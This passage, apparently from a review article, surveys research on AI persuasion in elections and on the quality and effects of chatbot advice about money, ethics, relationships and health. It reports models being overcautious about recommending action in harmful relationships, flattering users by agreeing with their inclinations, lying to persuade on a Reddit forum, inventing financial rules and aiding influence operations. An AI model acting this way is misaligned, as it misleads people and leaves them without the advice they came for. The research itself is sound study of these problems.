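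A determined company might still persuade people more than this experiment did. Velez and colleagues used restrained instructions and didn't train a model to persuade, though other researchers have found such training effective. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material. In other respects, persuasion was probably easier than in real life, because the researchers chose an issue on which opinions are weakly held and paid people to keep chatting. They tested one issue for eight weeks, so the experiment can't rule out a larger effect from a general political slant kept up for years.

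### From skill to influence

To change what a population thinks, a persuader has to reach people, hold their attention and change their minds, and the change has to last. Most experiments on language models measure only whether people change their minds, because the researchers recruit the audience and pay it to stay. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that the difficulty of getting anyone's attention will limit these systems for the foreseeable future.

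Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. On these figures, AI reduces the cost by a quarter to about half. A model can write an argument for almost nothing, so most of the remaining cost is presumably for finding someone to read it.

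Few people who receive campaign texts in the 2026 US midterms have anything like the conversations in the experiments. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* explains that a human usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells this service, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people reply and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Together, these rates mean that 0.5 to 2% of recipients have an exchange of that length. These are a seller's figures, but others are no higher. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the firm Convos messaged more than 1 million voters in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race and had more than 10,000 conversations, or about 1%.

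Suppose 1% of a million voters have a conversation that moves each of them 3 points towards a candidate, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments, and a third of that shift lasts until election day. Then 10,000 people end up 1 point warmer towards the candidate, and the average shift across the million is a hundredth of a point. A campaign might still think that worth paying for in a close race, but it is far smaller than the 2 to 3 points measured in the experiments. Chris Taylor, the candidate Convos supported in Wisconsin, won by a large margin, but nobody knows how she would have done without the texts.

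Many voters also dislike political texts. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she gets up to five a day and can't tell who is behind them. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democratic campaigns with technology, thinks AI is a poor way to "rescue channels that people already hate". Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, thinks it is unethical to use generative AI to talk to voters at all, although a disclaimer would help. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are texting with a virtual assistant.

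Some campaigns mainly want to listen to voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who was "pretty against AI" but adopted the chatbots because he wanted voters to feel heard. He called it probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. The chatbots record what each voter cares about, which the campaign can use even if the conversation changes nobody's mind.

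### Where is the effect?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can buy superhuman persuasion, we should already see its effects, and we don't. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had produced a late swing towards Republicans, they should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign used AI to text voters, 1.7% replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

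Tadepalli finds the same pattern abroad. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli thinks this is because experiments are persuasion in "easy mode". The participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the chatbot by default, whereas a canvasser has to get people's attention before they close the door.

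Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of it concerns AI-generated advertisements, but the experiments found the largest effects in conversations. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. The polls are inconclusive because the last ones would already reflect any earlier persuasion, and a half-point effect would be undetectable within a four-point error with many possible causes. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, when models were less capable, and investigators are more likely to catch clumsy operations than subtle ones.

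Linch argues that experiments could understate what models can do, because published studies lag behind the newest models and ethical rules stop researchers from letting a model lie as freely as a fraudster would. On the Reddit forum, where the model lied, it did better than OpenAI's ratings had suggested. Yet Linch concludes that AI's effects in the world are probably small for now. Linch places current systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include gaining attention and building relationships.

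Tadepalli's argument therefore counts against the claim that AI is already swinging elections by several points, but it doesn't rule out small effects, which only a large experiment could detect. Tadepalli's best evidence is the reply rates, because they measure the obstacle directly. Velez and colleagues found only a small effect, which is discouraging for would-be manipulators, but they warn that an effect of that size could matter in a close election, and that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots for more of their lives.

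### When voters ask

Tadepalli's examples all involve persuaders looking for an audience, but a chatbot already has one when a voter asks it whom to vote for. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports for NPR that millions of Americans looked to AI for election information before the midterms, and that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates.

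Questions about elections make up a tiny share of what people ask chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, users asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own service, 0.74% of conversations over the eight weeks concerned the midterms. These figures don't contradict McQue's, because a small share of a very large number of conversations can involve millions of people, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may ask about the election only once.

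Chatbots use persuasive techniques even without secret instructions to do so. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 everyday conversations with five models, starting from Reddit questions about politics, marketing, mental health and things people wanted explained. Another model checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human answers to the same posts. The models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies and the humans in 22.6%, while the humans relied more on negative emotions and personal experience.

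The audit's list of persuasion techniques includes logical reasons, encouragement and evidence, so an honest adviser who explained every recommendation would also score close to 100%. A high score therefore doesn't mean that chatbots are manipulating nearly everyone who talks to them. The users were also simulated, so the researchers couldn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. But the audit does show that a model asked for information usually supplies arguments too, and if those arguments favor one side, they reach people who were looking for an answer.

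Political parties have begun to take an interest in what chatbots tell voters. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that found chatbots explained the Republican economic message more coherently than the Democratic one. The study suggests that models reproduce a party's case better when campaign material, official records and news coverage all frame it the same way. A party that acted on this could influence chatbots' answers without access to the models.

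How much such answers change votes is unclear. Velez and colleagues expect the effect to be limited, because people who bring up politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, and they are usually the hardest to persuade. Someone who asks for a recommendation in an obscure local race, with no firm opinion and perhaps no other source, may be easier to persuade. The chatbot is then acting as an adviser, and its influence depends on whether people follow its advice.

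## How good is machine advice compared with human advice?

People who read advice without knowing who wrote it tend to rate a language model's answer at least as highly as a good human one. They have rated models' advice above the most popular replies on an advice forum and about equal to that of a newspaper's ethics columnist. Models do much worse when the right answer depends on exact rules, as in tax and pensions. Small models, at least, also seem reluctant to tell people to act. Almost all of this evidence concerns a single written reply to a written question, so it leaves out the questions a human adviser would ask first.

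### Four ways to judge advice

Suppose the nurse and a chatbot each write Joan a page about her father. To judge which page is better, someone could ask a hundred strangers which seems more helpful, or ask a few doctors who specialise in old age. They could also check each page against a list of what sound advice about falls should mention, such as medicines that cause dizziness, or find out what happens to families who follow each page's advice.

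These measures can rank the same pieces of advice differently. Strangers can tell whether advice is clear and kind, but most won't notice that it left out the medicines. Specialists will notice, though they may disagree about how much risk an old man should be free to take, and good writing can sway them too. A checklist catches the omission but may penalise it as heavily as a wrong recommendation. What happens to the families matters most, but sound advice sometimes turns out badly, so a researcher would have to follow many families for months, and most have settled for ratings instead.

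Ratings also depend on who readers think is advising them. In one experiment in *Me vs. the machine?*, everyone read advice from ChatGPT, but the researchers told some participants that another online worker had written it. Participants who knew the real source rated the same advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic. Researchers who want to compare only the text therefore have to hide its source.

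### Against the best of Reddit

In 2020, language models were bad at giving advice. *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving advice as a test of whether machines understand language, partly because a machine can't pass by matching a stored answer. Many different replies to the same problem can be equally helpful.

Researchers took 200 problems that people had posted on Reddit in the previous two weeks and had each model write a reply. Three online workers then chose between the model's reply and the top-voted human one without knowing which was which, and the majority decided. A model as good as the top-voted humans would have won half the time. The best model, T5, won 14.5%, even after training on about 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice. GPT-3, which was much larger but had no such training, won 4%. A simple program that found the most similar old post and copied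 its top reply did as well as GPT-3. The second most popular human reply won 41%.

The models' replies often failed because they were based on a misunderstanding of the problem. In one post, a manager in New Jersey asked whether their employer could legally require them to stay on the property for a whole shift and eat in an unheated tent. T5's reply was a question about whether there was a reason the manager couldn't leave, which the post had already explained. The workers also rated about 10% of GPT-3's replies as dangerous.

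A more recent comparison of the same kind had the opposite result. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a forum where people ask for help with self-discipline, and compared the top-voted comment and another popular comment on each with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 judges were teachers, counsellors, personal trainers, human resources staff and others whose jobs involve giving advice. The paper calls them experts but says they "may not technically be". Each judge read two posts, rated four unlabelled replies to each, and then ranked the replies.

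The judges rated both models above both human comments for effectiveness, clarity, support, fit to the person's situation, and whether they would ask the same source again. The models' lead grew when the judges ranked the replies by how much good each would do someone who followed it for several months. This ranking comes closer to measuring what would happen if people took the advice, but it is still the judges' guess. Many of the judges could tell which replies came from a machine and still preferred them.

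Some of the models' advantage may come from human commenters putting in less effort. On 25 of the posts, which the researchers reused in a second study, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top-voted comments 113. An unpaid person answering a stranger may stop at one good idea, while a model will write out a full plan. The models' training data might also have included the forum's posts. The researchers checked this with 20 newer posts, and GPT-4o won again, but three of the paper's authors judged the replies.

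GPT-4o also did slightly better than GPT-5, which was newer and stronger on general tests of ability. GPT-4o scored higher on every quality but one. The judges thought GPT-5 was slightly less inclined to please people at the expense of objective guidance. Kumar and colleagues conclude that progress on general benchmarks doesn't automatically produce better advice, but the evidence for this is modest. The two models came out about equal overall when the judges ranked the replies, and GPT-4o's lead on long-term benefit could have been due to chance. After OpenAI launched GPT-5, many users publicly asked the company to bring GPT-4o back, often because they liked the older model's tone. The judges may have been responding to that tone too, rather than to the quality of the advice.

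The two contests used different forums and different judges, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But the best model in 2020 lost about six times in seven, too large a gap for the choice of forum to explain. Models have become good at one part of advising, which is reading a stranger's account of an everyday problem and writing a sensible, encouraging reply. Neither contest tested advice that needs specialist knowledge, or compared a model with someone who was paid to help or who knew the person asking.

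### The Ethicist, the professors and the clergy

One study compared GPT-4 with a stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had the model answer 20 of these dilemmas, all published after its release. They showed it one of Appiah's replies so that a difference in style wouldn't decide the result.

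The judges were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, and all but one member of a panel of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi. The academics and clergy didn't write any of the advice, so the study can't show that GPT-4 advises better than they do.

Some judges saw one answer at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's average was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, which could easily be chance (95% interval −0.26 to 0.48). Other judges saw both answers, unlabelled, and picked the more useful one:

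| Judges | Share of choices that went to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| People recruited online | 59.6% |
| Professors and clergy | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |
| All judges | 57% |

Only the online group's preference and the overall preference differed significantly from an even split. The figure for the professors and clergy is the least certain, because the researchers assigned only 11 of them to this comparison. The interval around their result runs from about 34% to 75%, so experts in general might clearly prefer either Appiah or GPT-4.

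In a second experiment, 642 people recruited online considered the same dilemmas. Before reading any advice, they said they would rather hear from an AI than a human expert in 27.4% of cases. People who read both answers labelled with their authors chose the AI's in 46.8% of cases, and people who read them unlabelled chose it in 53.7%. The increase from 27.4% can't be attributed to reading the advice alone, because the researchers also changed the question from whose advice people would like to which answer was more useful. The labelled and unlabelled groups were asked the same question, so the change in wording can't explain the 7-point difference between them.

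A separate study, the comparison with GPT-4o that Queloz cites, found a clearer advantage for the machine, relying on 900 evaluators recruited online. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to judging advice this way. He argues that Appiah thinks long and hard about an answer, and that a reader who skims it may reject it for no good reason. He sees no sense in trusting the average verdict of casual readers over Appiah's own judgement. Meincke and colleagues' panel partly answers this objection, but only to a limited extent because it had just 17 members.

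When the researchers wrote to Appiah, he attributed the result to the model's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found through its broad training, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication. Both explanations are plausible. Because models are so persuasive, a reader who finds an answer useful may only have found it convincing. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, accepts that usefulness and persuasiveness are hard to separate. As for the cultural average, an answer that offends nobody will do well in a vote, but someone who writes to a philosopher may want a view that most people haven't thought of.

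These comparisons cover how well an adviser weighs moral considerations and explains a conclusion once somebody has written the situation down. Readers already judged GPT-4, a model from 2023, to be about level with a leading professional at this. It had some trouble giving concrete advice. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read its answer favoured the AI less than others had before reading anything. These were mostly less emotional questions, such as whether it is all right to move beach gear that someone has left unattended. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

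### Permission to act

A difference across four dilemmas could be a coincidence, but *Recognition Without Authorization* found a similar one across 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, another Reddit forum. It compared the top-voted comment on each post with advice from four models, using lists of words and phrases to measure the kind of advice each gave. Phrases such as "you can leave" counted as permission to act, while "you deserve better" or "that sounds really hard" counted as validation, because they support the person without endorsing any step.

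Commenters used permission phrases about five times as often as validation phrases, while models used validation phrases about four times as often as permission phrases. In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her grocery trips. In the top comment, a user called this controlling behaviour, told her "You do not need his permission to live your life", and advised her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, responded that her frustration was understandable and suggested a conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

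The models might have been cautious because they weren't sure what was going on. To check this, the study counted words about leaving as a share of all words about leaving or staying:

| Posts | Top-voted comments | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All 11,565 | 58% | 20% to 40% |
| 891 that all four models had classified as involving harm | 64% | 39% on average |
| 153 where at least 70% of comments leaned towards leaving | 87% | 34% to 57% |

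The gap hardly narrowed on the posts where all four models had identified harm, and it was widest where the commenters agreed most, which suggests that uncertainty was not what held the models back. They could apparently recognise a harmful relationship when asked to classify it, and still not advise leaving it.

The paper measured agreement with one forum, whose voters reward blunt certainty, so its results don't show that the models gave worse advice, and it doesn't claim that they did. Commenters hear one side of the story, can't check whether the person has anywhere to go, and never learn how things turned out. They also agreed most on familiar situations such as infidelity and controlling partners, which aren't necessarily the worst ones. If Kumar and colleagues' judges had read the same replies, they might have preferred the models'. Both studies used top-voted Reddit comments as the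 human advice, but one compared the models' advice with them and the other scored the models on agreeing with them, so the models could do well in the first and badly in the second.

The study also used cheap, small models and measured their advice by counting phrases, which is a crude method. DeepSeek's model gave the most direct advice, sometimes simply telling people to run. When the researcher prompted the models to answer as a commenter on the forum would, they recommended leaving more often, so at least part of their caution depended on the prompt. But on average, their answers contained even more validation relative to permission than before.

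Even so, the study identifies a part of advising that ratings of helpfulness can miss. Joan may already know that her father isn't safe and that she can't go on driving over every night, but she may have no one who will tell her that she is allowed to stop. An adviser who only tells her that her exhaustion is understandable is kind but doesn't help her stop. But if Joan is wrong about the danger, a friend who urges her to act will do more harm than a model that suggests she talk to her father first.

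### A lifetime of following financial advice

Financial advice can be tested more strictly, because economists can calculate what happens to someone who saves a given amount each year. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) did this for whole lifetimes in *AI Financial Advice*, a project from MIT and Stanford. They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and ask it about spending and investing. Then they simulated 1,000 people who asked GPT-5.2 similar questions every year from age 22 and followed its recommendations.

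In one simulated year, for example, a 26-year-old earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380 saved. The simulation takes a question that a real 25-year-old wrote about how to enjoy life more without sacrificing savings, and replaces the age and sums with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 suggests an emergency fund, investing perhaps 15% to 25% of each pay cheque, and a separate account for fun. A second model turns this advice into amounts, here $44,378 to spend and $17,845 to save. The simulation then randomly draws a salary change and an investment return, based on American data, and the person turns 27 and asks again.

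The researchers compared the results with what their respondents actually did. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while almost all the simulated people who followed the advice had passed that sum by 30. A third of respondents owned no shares, but nearly all the simulated people owned some, mostly through broad funds, and gradually moved into safer investments after about 45. This is roughly what textbooks recommend. The results were similar with a Google model and a newer OpenAI model. These results weren't guaranteed, because developers don't build general chatbots to improve household finances, and a chatbot that told people what they wanted to hear might have praised their existing habits.

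The advice was worse in the details. To describe how far it departed from economic theory, the researchers worked out what preferences someone would need for the advice to be ideal. One of these is the discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's spending compared with this year's. It is normally a little below 1, because people would rather have things sooner, but the advice implied 1.034. Compounded over 40 years, that is about 3.8 (1.034⁴⁰), so the advice suited a 25-year-old who cared almost four times as much about spending at 65 as about spending now. GPT-5.2 may have recommended too much saving because people usually fall short of their targets, as a doctor might recommend more exercise than a patient needs. But someone who followed the advice exactly would have lived too frugally.

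The advice also followed rules of thumb. Almost a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of the withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of a person's assets, a popular limit among financial advisers. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, the advice led them to cut their spending by about half, even though most had savings meant for that situation. The advice covered where to put new savings but seldom included rebalancing existing holdings.

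Better questions helped with some of this. People's descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a sum in dollars. "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is," Choukhmane says in Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*. So the researchers wrote a prompt that gave full financial details, stated assumptions about taxes and returns, and told the model to act as a professional trained in lifetime planning. The implied discount factor fell to 0.99 and people spent more evenly over their lives, though they still didn't rebalance. Adding the missing figures to people's own questions made little difference. The improvement came from the rest of the expert prompt, which most people wouldn't know how to write, whereas a good human adviser would know to plan over a lifetime without being told.

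The model also recommended putting less money in shares when women asked than when men did. About two-thirds of the difference came from what men and women wrote. The other third appeared when the researchers labelled identical questions as coming from a man or a woman. Some differences might be justified, since women live longer on average, but the answers included no explanation of any such adjustment.

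This project tests financial advice on how much to save and roughly where to put the money. It comes closest to measuring what would happen if people followed the advice. But the simulated people followed every recommendation for the rest of their lives, and Choukhmane and colleagues stress that they measured the effect of following advice, not of receiving it.

### Wrong answers to 57% of questions

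*Artificial Authority*, published in September 2026 by the British company Saturn, seems to contradict all this. It reports that leading chatbots made mistakes in 57% of their answers to questions about money. Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, who have an interest in the public distrusting free chatbots, so the figure deserves scrutiny.

Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, describes the method. Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, and left one retired model out of the average. The questions covered matters such as debt, mortgages, student loans, pensions and inheritance tax. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required:

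| | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 5) | 39% |
| Easiest questions, all models | 46% |
| Hard questions, all models | 88% |

More than half of the answers that failed under this standard were incomplete. A missing figure, limit or deadline caused 18.4% of the failures, and other kinds of incompleteness caused 37.1%. Invented rules caused 6.1%. If 57% of all answers failed, about 3.5% of all answers (0.57 × 6.1%) failed because the model made up a rule.

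That is still a lot of invented rules for something that millions of people consult, and some of the errors would have been expensive. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the *Financial Times*, gives two examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 misexplained a pension rule in a way that could have cost a user £17,500 in tax. Another answer claimed that people can stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad. Leaving out a deadline can be just as costly. The British consumer organisation Which? found similar problems to those Saturn found. Its *Can you trust AI?* reports that all the AI tools it tested made repeated factual errors, including about how much people may put into a tax-free savings account. The tools also tended to overlook how rules differ between parts of the UK.

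Saturn's result and the lifetime simulation can both be right because they test different parts of financial advice. A model can be vague or slightly off about how much to save and still help, because someone who saves 15% of their pay instead of 17% will hardly notice the difference. But it has to get a tax limit exactly right, since a person who exceeds the limit may get a bill.

Each test also misses almost everything the other measures. The simulation applies taxes automatically and leaves out housing, insurance and the management of debts, so a false rule about student loans would never leave a simulated person worse off. Under Saturn's marking, an answer that omitted one required limit would fail, even if it persuaded someone with no savings to start an emergency fund. Choukhmane and colleagues compared the advice with what Americans already do, which leaves plenty of room for improvement,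 while Saturn compared it with a complete answer.

Neither result shows how a human adviser would have done. Saturn's headline figures compare models with one another, and a busy professional answering 121 questions from memory might also have left things out. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that human financial advice is often expensive, sometimes poor and subject to conflicts of interest. Only about 9% of British adults take regulated financial advice, according to 金融界, so without a chatbot many would ask a relative or guess.

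If Joan asked a chatbot whether she should build up some savings before her father's care begins, it would probably give her sensible advice. If she asked whether the value of his house affects how much he must pay, she should check the answer with someone who knows the current rules. Saturn found that the models gave wrong answers in the same fluent, authoritative tone as right ones, so she would have little chance of spotting a mistake herself.

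## Do people follow machine advice, and are they better off for it?

People often act on a language model's advice, even about serious problems, but there is little evidence that they end up better off. In a British trial, people who had talked to GPT-4o about a personal problem felt no better two to three weeks later than people who had talked to it about a hobby. In a medical experiment, people who consulted a model were worse at working out what might be wrong with a patient than people who mostly used a search engine. Students who used a well-being app for six weeks reported some benefits, but the researchers compared them with students who had no app.

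### After one conversation with GPT-4o

In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of the people who received personal advice said they had followed it, against 59.5% of the control group. The control group chatted about hobbies, but GPT-4o made suggestions to them too, in about two of every five exchanges. For example, it might have told a man who mentioned his old guitar that ten minutes' practice a day would get him playing again. If he did it, he could report having followed the advice.

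The control group therefore shows how readily people report following a chatbot's suggestions. Some suggestions are easy to follow, some people want to seem cooperative, and some were going to do the thing anyway. If Joan tells GPT-4o that she keeps meaning to talk to her brother about the care home, and it suggests that she do so, she may report following the advice even though it changed nothing. Such cases also inflate the 75.6%. If they are about equally common in both groups, subtracting the control group's 59.5% removes them, so the remaining 16 points better measure the model's influence. The trial doesn't show whether people follow a model more readily than a friend or a doctor, because nobody in it talked to a human adviser.

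People followed advice on serious matters too. They were most likely to follow it when their problem was moderately severe, but 62% of those who called their problem very severe also said they had done what GPT-4o suggested. Another model classified the advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was, and people followed more than 60% of the advice with the highest stakes. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust how much they rely on AI to the risks involved. That may be true, but following high-stakes advice often isn't a mistake in itself, since someone with a worrying symptom does well to follow advice to see a doctor.

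The advice was also rarely harmful. The researchers had clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors rate examples of good and harmful advice, then used the ratings to train a filter that checked every message before participants saw it. Of GPT-4o's messages, 0.09% potentially contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message. But most participants had fairly mild problems, and a single short conversation can't show what happens to someone in a crisis who talks to a chatbot every night.

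The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood and well-being into one score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly lower than the hobby group (a difference of 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.15), perhaps because thinking about a hobby is more pleasant than thinking about a problem. Two to three weeks later, the difference had nearly disappeared (0.02 lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Motivated people may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. The researchers also found no sign of lasting harm, as about 6 to 8% of people in every group, including the hobby group, moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety.

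General well-being is a crude measure of whether advice helped. Good advice might help Joan choose a night carer without improving her mood, and most of the benefit would go to her father, who would not be surveyed. Even 20 minutes with a wise friend might not make someone happier three weeks later. But the researchers also asked people more directly whether the advice they had followed made them feel better, and the advice groups' answers were no more positive than the hobby group's. If GPT-4o had solved many people's problems, those answers should have shown some difference.

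### An adviser that people liked

People can think highly of an adviser without changing what they do. In the donation experiment from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed it with OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. Those with an adviser knew whether it was supposed to be a person or a machine.

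Participants rated the model as more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, by nearly a standard deviation on each measure. The model wrote 525 words in a typical conversation, compared with 65 from a human, and it was more likely to share facts about the charity and give reasons for its recommendation. Yet people who had talked to the model gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to a human and £30.40 for those who had talked to nobody. These differences could easily be due to chance.

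This seems to contradict the experiment in which Claude raised far more for charity than professional canvassers did. Claude's conversations increased donations by about a fifth of the money available, equivalent to roughly £20 out of £97, which a study of this size would have detected. But Claude had instructions to persuade people to donate, while ChatGPT-5.5 had instructions only to advise them and stay on topic. The sums ChatGPT suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. In 87% of conversations, it also agreed, openly or implicitly, with what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

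When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, however, it adapted its advice to each person, and people ended up giving about what they had originally intended. The two experiments are compatible because the model was told which way to push people in only one of them. The deployer decides whether the model advising Joan gets such an instruction.

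### Following advice without its reasons

People who follow a model's advice may be convinced by its reasons or may simply accept its verdict. Philosophers use the term "moral deference" for accepting a moral judgement because someone else made it, without grasping the reasons. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three experiments with people in the UK to try to tell such deference apart from being convinced by reasons.

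The researchers tested advice on everyday dilemmas. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then discover you could get $300 for it online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for keeping the promise and four for taking the money. In the first experiment, 189 people read advice on six such dilemmas. The researchers told some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read the selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. The stated source made no detectable difference to their answers, though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT.

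People's opinion of an adviser is therefore an unreliable guide to whether they will follow its advice, yet much of the research on health chatbots measures only opinions and plans. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* describes experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's, but notes that the evidence is largely about intentions rather than behavior.

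In the second experiment, 490 people asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. Half got useful answers. The other half got nonsense, such as a recommendation to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance, and rated it far lower. Everyone then saw one of two dilemmas, along with advice from the first experiment that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. Those who had received nonsense shifted towards this advice about as much as the others.

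Liu and colleagues' quiz takers, by contrast, trusted Claude less after they caught it making a false argument. The two results may be compatible, because a quiz taker who doesn't know the answer has to rely on the adviser's honesty, so a past deception matters a great deal. Someone reading about the laptop can judge the new advice for herself, and it looked fine. AdviceAI had also been silly rather than deceitful.

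Landes and colleagues' third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the advice. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to everyone. One group also read good reasons for it, another read only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and the last read absurd reasons, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels that selling at the higher price would make the reader a legend. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards taking the money, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of the recommendation with good reasons. The absurd reasons backfired, moving people about 7 points towards keeping the promise.

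They conclude that people check whether moral advice seems good enough and follow it if nothing looks wrong. The evidence that people reject advice with patently bad reasons is fairly clear, although the researchers hadn't predicted that such advice would move people in the opposite direction. The evidence that good reasons add nothing is weaker. Judging by the figures, the group given good reasons moved by about 10 points, so the reasons may have helped a little, but too little for the experiment to confirm. Most adults could also have supplied these reasons for themselves, such as that an extra $100 would be useful. If a model told Joan that one of her father's medicines can cause dizziness, it would be telling her something she didn't know, and she might respond quite differently. That would fit the experiments on conspiracy theories, where a model without evidence failed to change people's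 minds.

An earlier experiment had a similar result with a much harder dilemma. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked Americans in May 2023 whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that would otherwise kill five people. When ChatGPT argued for it, 70% said yes, compared with 27% when it argued against. When it gave advice without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. Advice attributed to an unnamed "moral advisor" had about the same effect.

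Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a painful choice, whoever offers it. If so, people don't defer only to machines, but machines make deferring easier because a chatbot, unlike an expert human adviser, is available at any hour. ChatGPT has since stopped taking sides on this dilemma, so the results show how people respond to advice rather than what a current model would tell them.

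### What gets lost between the model and the patient

Following advice helps only if the advice fits the case. The comparisons in the previous section mostly gave models a clear written account of the problem, whereas a person with chest pain has to decide what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference matters.

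Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home, with anything from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Each included some irrelevant details, as real life does. The researchers gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public, who had to say which medical conditions they were considering and what care the patient needed, on a five-step scale from looking after oneself to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or the National Health Service website.

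When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. But people who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half of cases. People with a model chose the right care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, while the models alone chose it in 56.3%. People in all the groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

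The transcripts show where the knowledge went missing:

| Stage | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first problem was that people often left out information the models needed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 of them opened with an incomplete message. In only seven of those, the person added more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

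The second loss was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were right, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. One participant explained the decision by saying that the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

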